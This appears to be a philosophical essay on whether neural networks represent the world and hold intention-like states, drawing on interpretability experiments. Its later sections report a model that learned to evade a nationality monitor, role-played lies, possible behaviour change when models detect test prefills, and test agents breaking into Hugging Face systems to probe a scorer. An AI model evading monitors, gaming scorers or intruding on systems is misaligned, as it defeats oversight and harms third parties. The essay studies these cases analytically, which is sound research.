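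In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of Othello moves such as "E3". As Freeborn emphasises, they never gave it the rules or showed it a board. The model has about 25 million parameters. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

The network might have learned to produce legal moves from superficial statistics about which moves tend to follow which. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy to explain the alternative, that the network keeps track of the board. If a player who had only heard the moves called out started calling out legal moves, and you then found two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matched the current position, you would conclude that the player was using the seeds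 to keep track of the game. You could test this by swapping a seed for one of the other sort and listening to whether the next call changed.

Li and colleagues used probes to read the state of the board from the network's activations. They then edited the activations to change the state of a chosen square. Grzankowski reports that the network's next predictions fitted the edited board instead of the real one. The network's encoding of the board therefore passes the tests for information and use. It also passes the test for error, at least in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because the edit led the network to make mistakes about the actual game.

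Their linear probes had failed to find the board, so they had to use more complicated ones. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that linear probes work if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". Algebra suggests why. Let $s$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when $s \times t = 1$ and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only add up multiples of $s$ and $t$, and no such sum equals their product for all four combinations. A network could therefore represent the board perfectly even if a linear probe for black and white fails to find it.

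A failed probe is thus weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, because the researchers may have looked for the wrong property. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes of chess-playing models also succeeded only when they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours". A linear probe for the chess board scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly reported pieces and gives no credit for blank squares or the starting position.

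In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello research with seven language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, and found that the models had learned very similar features of it. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network.

It is less clear whether Othello-GPT has a single model of the board. It could instead have many neurons that each follow a narrow rule, such as "if someone has just played E3 and D3 was mine, D3 is now yours". Together the rules might give the right board in most games and the wrong one in unusual games. This would be what Freeborn calls "fractured" understanding, in which a network relies on many partial solutions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looks for neurons that follow rules,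 but it also describes the network as updating its model of the board and then using it to find legal moves. The two descriptions are compatible, since narrow rules could do the updating. A probe that reads the board correctly in ordinary games doesn't show how general those rules are.

### What a program does

A computer program has a definite state after every command, just as an Othello board does after every move. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, treat the meaning of a program as the sequence of states it goes through when it runs. They tested whether a language model could learn this meaning from text that never showed the intermediate states.

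Jin and Rinard's programs control a robot on a grid of 64 squares, some of which contain obstacles or markers. The robot has five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training example consisted of five starting grids, the five grids that a program turned them into, and the program itself, all written as text. Jin and Rinard trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 such examples. They tested it by giving it new pairs of grids and asking it to write a program that would turn the first grid in every pair into the second. By the end of training, it succeeded 92.4% of the time.

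Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict three things from the model's activations as it wrote each command: where the robot would now be relative to its starting point, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. But the probes might have been able to compute these from activations that only recorded the commands so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the same activations and changed what the commands meant. In one version, they swapped "turn left" with "turn right". In another, they changed all five commands, so that "move", for example, meant "turn left". They then trained new probes to predict the robot's state under each set of meanings. If the activations contained only a list of commands, the new probes should have been as accurate as the original ones.

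| Meaning of the commands | Linear probe | One-layer network | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Left and right swapped | 57.3% | 76.7% | 80.6% |
| All five changed | 53.1% | 66.7% | 76.1% |

Every kind of probe scores highest on the original meanings when accuracy on all three features is combined. This is good evidence that the activations contain more than a list of commands, though it is hard to say how much more. Swapping left and right lowers the most powerful probe's score by only 1.7 points, but a small drop is expected even if the model represents the robot's position, because the new path is mostly a mirror image of the old one. Changing the meanings of all five commands lowers the scores more, but it also makes four commands turn the robot, up from two. The robot's direction then changes more often, which could make it harder for any probe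 to predict.

Jin and Rinard call this an intervention, but they changed the meanings that the probes had to learn, not the model's activations. The experiment therefore tests whether the activations contain the information, with a better control than most, but leaves open whether the model uses it to write its programs. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose along with the model's success. This would be expected if the model used the information, but more training could also explain both increases.

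The result counts against Bender and Koller's view of what a system can learn from programs. They had conceded that a system might learn what programs mean from examples paired with tests, but only if its designer had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's model was not equipped to do this. However, its training text described the grids as well as the programs, so the text contained evidence of what the programs did. The meaning of these programs also doesn't depend on what anyone intended, since the robot turns left even if the programmer typed "turn left" by mistake.

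### Accurate orbits without gravity

The board and the grid experiments both found something that a model needed in order to do its task. A network might also predict events very well without representing what causes them. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the paths of planets. For Newton, a planet's path results from a force between it and the sun,

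$F = G\dfrac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The network's predictions were very accurate, and Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned anything like this law.

An ordinary probe wouldn't be a good test, because a powerful one might calculate the force itself from the masses and the distance. Vafa and colleagues instead gave the network a little information about a new task and observed how it extrapolated. Many rules fit a few examples, so the rule a learner chooses reveals its assumptions. For example, someone who continues 2, 4, 8 with 16 has assumed that the numbers double, while someone who continues with 14 has assumed that the gaps grow by two. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should extrapolate to the forces that Newton's law predicts.

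Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions of force, and it found a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why, notes that training on as many as 20 billion tokens had not helped.

On this evidence, the network's Newtonian force fails even the test for information, in the sense that the network had not made the force easy to learn from its internal states. The network may still have represented the planets' positions and the shapes of their orbits, which was all its task required. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and his description was about the planets too. But accurate predictions of effects don't show that a network has learned their cause. Likewise, a network that correctly predicts when people will raise a cup to their lips may not have learned why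 they do it.

### Words a model has not said

Most of these experiments used small networks trained for one task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied commercial models made by their own company, Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find out which concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

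At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to this list in a middle layer would affect the list in the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$

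where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying a model's activations by $J_\ell$ and then applying its usual final step gives a ranking of the words that those activations tend to make it say, now or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need labelled examples of a property that a researcher has chosen in advance. But it can only find concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses in a single token.

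In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out $3^2 - 2$. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number was in the prompt or the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". Swapping the activation for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", while leaving everything else unchanged, made the model answer "Rugby".

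They also used a separate method to find a model's full representation of a concept, and divided it into the part that the lens could express and the rest. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the activations. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

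The lens picks out activations by their effect on the words a model says, so we would expect swapping them to change what it says. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this about their basic result. They also found that models still write fluently with these states suppressed but struggle with more complex reasoning, which is better evidence that the models use the states for something besides naming.

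The sport experiment passes the tests for information and use, but it hardly tests for error, because a model asked to think of any sport can't choose a wrong one. Replacing "nine" with "eight" while the model calculates $3^2 - 2$ would be a better test, since the answer "six" would be a mistake.

The lens can also miss information that a model is using. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked for the part of speech instead. The model must have been responding to the grammar both times, so a concept's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model lacks it.

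Outsiders have begun to examine this research. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache questioned the Anthropic team while it was writing its report, and they write in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), that the report changed partly in response. Both publications also discuss consciousness, but a state can pass all three tests for representation whether or not the system is conscious.

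### Does "representation" say too much?

Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *An Alternative to Cognitivism*, object to describing networks in terms of representation at all. The programmer of a conventional computer can decide that a 1 in a certain place means "door open". Nobody assigns meanings to the activations in a network's middle layers, and the network solves its task without such meanings. Beckmann and colleagues argue that treating these activations as symbols for things in the world comes from a philosophical outlook rather than a technical finding.

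A probe's label comes from the researcher, but the interpretation can still be tested. If part of Othello-GPT's activity represents the board, editing any square in that representation should change the predicted moves according to the rules of Othello. Someone who avoided the word "representation" could still list the effect of each edit, but the list would give no reason to expect the next edit to follow the same rules.

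Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, takes the middle position that networks contain "functional concept proxies". These structures serve many of the functions that concepts serve for people, but break down in some circumstances in ways that real concepts wouldn't. For example, a proxy for "horse" might let a network find horses in thousands of photographs but fail on a drawing that a child would recognise. This is a reason to test a representation in unfamiliar conditions before assuming it matches the human concept with the same name.

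These experiments show that networks can have internal states about things nobody labelled for them, and that researchers can sometimes demonstrate this despite the networks' opacity. But the states are about game boards, robots, numbers and sports, so the experiments don't show that any network represents why a person picked up a cup. To show that, someone would have to find a state that represents the person's purpose in a network that watches people, and then change that state.

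Researchers who probe a network might not know what to look for. Boge's "Actually Smart Hans Problem" is that a network may succeed by using real features of the world for which people have no concept. The classifier that Cavallo and colleagues trained on grasps could tell reaching to drink from reaching to pour by differences that most viewers missed. A deep network might represent such a difference in a way that matches no human word, and researchers who probed only for "thirsty" or "tidying up" could conclude that it represented nothing about the person's purpose.

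## Do networks have states that work like intentions?

A network that tracks an Othello board has states about the board, but an intention is about something the agent is going to do. Someone could therefore accept everything researchers have found about game boards and orbits and still deny that networks have intentions of their own. To answer that critic, researchers would have to find a state that functions as an intention.

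Searle's account suggests five checks for such a state:

1. Outcome: it represents a result before the result occurs.
2. Cause: it produces the behaviour that leads to the result.
3. Correction: it adjusts the behaviour if something goes wrong on the way.
4. Ending: it stops driving the behaviour once the result has occurred.
5. Ownership: it marks the behaviour as the system's own.

The check for ownership reflects Searle's view that people normally know whether they are doing something or it is just happening to them. He discusses patients whose hands moved when the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated their brains with an electrode. The patients told Penfield that he, not they, had moved their hands.

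Anscombe's two shopping lists show how to check for a cause. If somebody secretly adds butter to the shopper's list before he sets out, he buys butter, but adding it to the detective's list doesn't change what the shopper buys. A state that only predicts what a network will do is like the detective's list, so changing it should not change the network's behaviour.

The checks are easier to pass than they look, since even a thermostat arguably passes every one except ownership. It turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it is warm enough. Searle would deny that a program had intentions even if it passed all five, so passing them would show only that a state works like an intention.

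### A robot built to Searle's design

Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, used Searle's terms to design a neural model that controls a simulated robot. The robot is a small vehicle with a camera and an arm. Short coloured cubes around it serve as canvases, and tall blocks serve as paint buckets. The robot's goal is to turn a canvas a particular colour by painting it. The resulting colour depends on both the paint and the canvas, and the robot learns the rules by trying different combinations.

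The model consists of "fields" of artificial neurons. Each position in a field stands for a value of something, such as a colour or a location. The activation $u$ at position $x$ changes over time according to

$\tau \dot{u}(x,t) = -u(x,t) + h + \sum_i s_i(x,t) + \int \omega(x-x')\,\sigma(u(x',t))\,dx'$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of change, $h$ is a negative resting level and the $s_i$ are inputs from the senses or from other fields. The function $\sigma$ is close to 0 when the activation is well below zero and close to 1 when it is well above. The weight $\omega$ is positive for nearby positions and negative for distant ones, so active neurons support their neighbours and suppress the rest. As a result, a peak of activity can form at one position and stay there despite distractions. In the field that controls driving, the position of the peak represents the robot's destination.

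A single neuron that excites itself shows how such a state can last and then end. In an example with invented numbers, the neuron has a resting level of −5 and adds 6 to its own activation whenever that activation is above zero. An input of 5.5 raises the activation to 0.5, which starts the self-excitation and brings the activation to 6.5. When the input disappears, the activation falls only to 1, so the neuron stays active. An inhibiting input of −2 then pushes the activation below zero, which stops the self-excitation, and the neuron remains inactive even after the inhibition ends.

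In Tekülve and Schöner's model, that inhibition comes from a signal for the condition of satisfaction. Each intention sends a prediction of its result to a separate field, which compares the prediction with what the robot perceives. If they match, the signal switches the intention off. Another signal, for a "condition of dissatisfaction", switches it off if the attempt fails.

In one simulation, the robot needed yellow paint. It had already seen a purple bucket, a purple canvas, a yellow canvas and a yellow bucket. Only the yellow bucket matched both of the robot's cues, "yellow" and "tall", so a peak formed at the bucket's location and the robot drove there. In a longer run, it also had to find a canvas of a certain colour but had no memory of one. After about 22 seconds, the dissatisfaction signal ended the attempt to remember, and the robot began to explore. The first object it found in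 the right colour was a bucket, so it kept exploring until it found a canvas, and painted it.

The design includes a represented outcome, a cause and an ending, but it allows correction only between movements. The robot changed its approach when its memory failed and when it found the wrong object. While it was driving, however, the model shut off the signal from its position sensor. If someone had pushed the robot off course, the model couldn't have detected this until the robot stopped. A person reaching for a cup can adjust in mid-reach if the cup moves, and Searle's intention-in-action is supposed to provide this kind of guidance.

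The model has only a rudimentary version of ownership. A detector responds when a canvas changes colour while the robot is spraying it, and Tekülve and Schöner conclude that the system can detect events caused by its own intentional acts. But the detector relies on timing, so it would presumably respond in the same way if another robot painted the canvas at that moment.

Tekülve and Schöner call the model's goals "entirely trivial and static" because the desired colour is fixed. The robot learned which paints produce which colours, but its designers built in the structure that makes its states work like intentions. The model is good evidence that artificial neurons can have states with this structure, but it doesn't show whether training can produce them.

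### Plans in a puzzle-solving network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve, which makes it important to plan ahead.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. "Model-free" means its designers gave it no explicit model of how the board responds to a move. The network updates its activations three times before each move.

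Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether and from which direction the player would next step onto each square, and whether and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The correct answers depend on the network's later moves, so nobody can know them until the game is over. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

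The researchers changed these states to test whether they were plans or only forecasts. They made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. Without any changes to its states, the network took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted a change as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights.

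| What they changed | Layer | Trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The player's route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The player's route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| The box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| The box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So these states are more like the shopper's list than the detective's, though the comparison is rough because some random probes had much larger effects than others. The researchers also suppressed the short route at every step, so the results don't show that the network would have stayed on the long route if they had stopped halfway.

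Some evidence suggests that the network corrects its plans. In some games, it first planned to push a box along a route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer route. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. It also adapted its plans when the researchers made walls appear or disappear. These are individual examples, but Bush and colleagues measured a related effect across 1,000 games. When they made the player stand still for five steps at the start, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the plans became better predictions of what the network later did.

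The evidence that a plan ends when its goal is reached is weaker. The probes predict only future pushes, so the arrow on a square should disappear once the last box has left it, whether or not the network registers success. A better test would be to move a box onto its target by hand while the network was still pushing it there. If the plan was to get the box onto the target, the remaining arrows for that box should vanish. If the network had only settled on a series of pushes, it might send the player to where the box used to be.

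It is also unclear how far the result applies to other networks. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in any environment. The activations in their main network form an eight-by-eight grid that matches the Sokoban board, which may make planning in that game easier to learn.

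### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could write a poem by improvising each line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Researchers at Anthropic investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. They gave the model a line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Their method divides a model's activations into "features", patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

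TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how the researchers then suppressed some of the features. Without the feature for words that rhyme with "it", the model ended the line with "jaguar". When they kept that feature but suppressed the one for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit".

They also inserted the features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The insertion also affected the rest of the line. After a line about the moon's gentle light, the model had written about a peaceful night, but with "green" inserted it wrote about a meadow. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some of its plans.

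This is good evidence that the model can represent an outcome in advance and that the representation affects what it writes. It does not show that the model can adjust to a disturbance and still reach its goal, because replacing "rabbit" with "green" changes the goal. To test that, researchers would have to keep the goal and disturb the line, for instance by making the model begin with "His hunger grew slowly until". If the state works like an intention, the model should find another way to reach "rabbit".

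An intention would have to end differently in a language model than in Tekülve and Schöner's robot. In this kind of model, the activations at one position in a text do not change when the text gets longer, because each position receives information only from earlier ones. Success therefore can't switch off the state at the line break after the model has written "rabbit"; at most, the model can stop using it. Researchers could test whether it does by changing the state after the line is finished and checking whether the next line stays the same.

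### Telling its own words from inserted ones

People who use a language model through its programming interface can sometimes write part of its reply themselves, a practice called prefilling. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used prefilling to test whether a model can distinguish the words it meant to produce from words someone else inserted. In one example, Lindsey prefilled a reply with "bread", which didn't fit the conversation, and in the next turn the model said the word had been an accident.

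Lindsey then repeated the test but added the pattern for the concept of bread to the model's activations at a point before the inserted word. This time the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was identical in both cases, so the different answers must have come from the activations. This is possible because a model can draw on its activations for earlier text when it answers.

When the model disowned "bread", it resembled Penfield's patients, who disowned the movements he had caused. When it accepted the word, it was wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word both times. The result suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something, but that they can mislead it. Lindsey says the capacity is highly unreliable and depends on the context. It was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

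A more modest explanation of the experiment is that the added pattern could have made the word seem to fit the conversation, just as someone who has been thinking about bread may find it less surprising to have said "bread", even without remembering any intention to say it. If the model was checking what it had in mind before it replied, adding the pattern after the inserted word should have much less effect than adding it before.

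*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues) investigates whether leading models can tell that someone has altered their earlier messages. Many safety tests rely on inserted text, and a model that recognised it might behave differently. However, a model could also recognise inserted text by its style. Lindsey's comparison avoids this problem because the words stay the same.

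A model can be wrong about how it produced an answer even when it wrote the words itself. The Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total in one part of the network and working out the last digit in another. When they asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

None of these experiments applies all five checks to one trained network, and ending has the least evidence of the five. The Sokoban network gives the best evidence of correction, but the experiments on it didn't test whether it distinguishes its own moves from moves forced on it. Lindsey's experiment tests ownership, but it involves only a single word, so there is nothing to correct along the way.

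A coding agent would suit a fuller test. Researchers would first look for a state that represents the program passing its tests, then change that state to see whether the agent's work changes. They could then remove a tool halfway through the job to see whether the agent adjusts, or secretly fix the program to see whether it stops. Finally, they could add a line of code themselves and ask the agent whether it wrote that line.

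### Intention as the reason for an action

Looking for states like these requires access to a network's activations, which outsiders often don't have. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention that an observer can apply to behaviour. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would no longer want to water them if they were guaranteed to grow anyway. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also guaranteed the outcome.

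Suppose that growing plants are worth 10 to Alice and that watering costs her 2 in effort. Watering is then worth 8, while doing nothing is worth 0 because the plants die. If the plants would grow regardless, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is at least as good as watering, so she intends them to grow. Watering also makes the path muddy, which she doesn't care about. A guarantee that the path would be muddy anyway would leave doing nothing at 0, so she doesn't intend the mud. In symbols, the agent intends the outcomes $Y$ of its choice $\pi$ if there is an alternative $\hat{\pi}$ such that

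$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$

where $U$ is the value to the agent, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over whatever the agent can't predict, and the subscript $Y_\pi$ means that $Y$ turns out as it would have under $\pi$. The set $Y$ must not contain anything unnecessary, which keeps out side effects such as the mud. (The full definition also allows an agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.)

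The definition gives a sensible answer about Anscombe's man at the pump, if he knows about the poison and pumps only for the money. He would stop pumping if he were guaranteed his wages anyway, but not if the household were guaranteed to be poisoned anyway. He therefore intends to earn the wages but not to poison the household. The definition also covers means. A robot that has to acquire beans to make coffee intends to acquire them, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

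These calculations need the agent's beliefs and values, which an observer may not know. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which the observer guarantees the outcome whatever the agent does and checks whether the agent then acts differently. They prove the two versions agree for an agent that chooses the best action in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

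They apply this version to networks that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In the ordinary game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers put the coin in front of a network trained on that game, the network carried on to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for going there. A network trained with coins in many different places did change course for the coin. By this definition, the first network had therefore scored well at collecting coins in training without intending to collect them.

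#### What the definition finds in language models

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. A user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin instead. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

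In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. The apple was a control for whether mentioning any fruit would have the same effect. When they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

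The definition gave a questionable answer in one case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach him. But it may also have known all along, and the explicit mention may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. The teaching could then have been intentional.

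These are single conversations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 behaved this way. Because rewording alone can change a model's answer, a proper test would repeat each conversation many times and include versions with irrelevant additions for comparison. If "A delivery is already on its way" changed the advice as often as mentioning the ambulance did, the change would be weak evidence about intention.

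A change in behaviour is also weak evidence of a goal. A printed leaflet could advise people who haven't called an ambulance to call one, and give different advice to people who have. It would pass the ambulance test, though nobody thinks a leaflet intends anything. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural definition may apply to very many kinds of systems, and they consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. They say it is unclear whether a language model is close enough.

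Davidson's climber is a problem for the test even though he is a person. If the other man had already been safely off the rope, the thought of dropping him wouldn't have unnerved the climber and loosened his grip. His behaviour depends on the outcome in the way the test requires, yet he didn't let go intentionally. To exclude cases like this, an observer has to know how the outcome influenced the behaviour, which is a reason to examine a network's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

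### Different minds behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine what an agent wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes how this problem arises when researchers try to decide whether a model intends to deceive. It uses the example of a dog that whines at the door although it doesn't need to go out. The dog may have learned that whining gets the door open, or it may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably following a habit.

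The same question arises about a model trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but an automatic monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have represented the monitor and planned to mislead it, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing more harshly about these applicants, with no representation of the monitor. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers the reflex more likely because the training task was so narrow, but says that only further investigation could settle the question.

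Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model intends to deceive. In one test, the prompt told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent guarding documents, and that the President was asking about a breach after an incident. The model replied that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The test would count the reply as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction with no intent to deceive, like an actor speaking a false line.

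A false statement can also come from a changed belief. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after the user tried to talk it out of the role. But in tests like the one with the secret service agent, it almost always gave up the role when the user told it to stop role-playing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that the prompt about Qwen may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying when it gave the wrong name.

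Even a person's beliefs may not have precise contents. Someone who has forgotten her keycard may believe that she left it at home without definitely believing that it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. Her belief still explains why she doesn't search the office. It would be unreasonable to demand more precision from a network.

The philosopher David Chalmers calls explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler, "propositional interpretability". This requires more than finding a concept. The feature for "rabbit" at the end of the poem's first line is about rabbits or the word "rabbit", but it could belong to the intention to end the next line with that word, the belief that the word rhymes with "grab it", or the expectation that a reader will think of it. Searle would say that these states differ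 in content or in mode. The intention is the best of these candidates, because suppressing and inserting features changed how the line ended. The experiments don't show whether its content is "I will write 'rabbit'" or just "'rabbit' comes next".

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is easier to interpret because it consists of sentences. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* treats an explicit statement of intent in this reasoning as generally unambiguous evidence of deception. It adds that the reasoning does not always accurately describe what produced the answer, and that later models might deceive people without writing anything down.

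The motive attributed to an AI agent can affect how people try to prevent its behaviour. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not remove the agents' main reason for breaking in.

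Researchers could use Ward and colleagues' definition to check this reading. They could repeat the test in a simulated network, giving some agents a full description of the scorer and others the answers. If the main goal of the break-ins was to understand the scorer, the description should stop most of them, but if the goal was to get the answers, agents given only the description should keep trying to break in.
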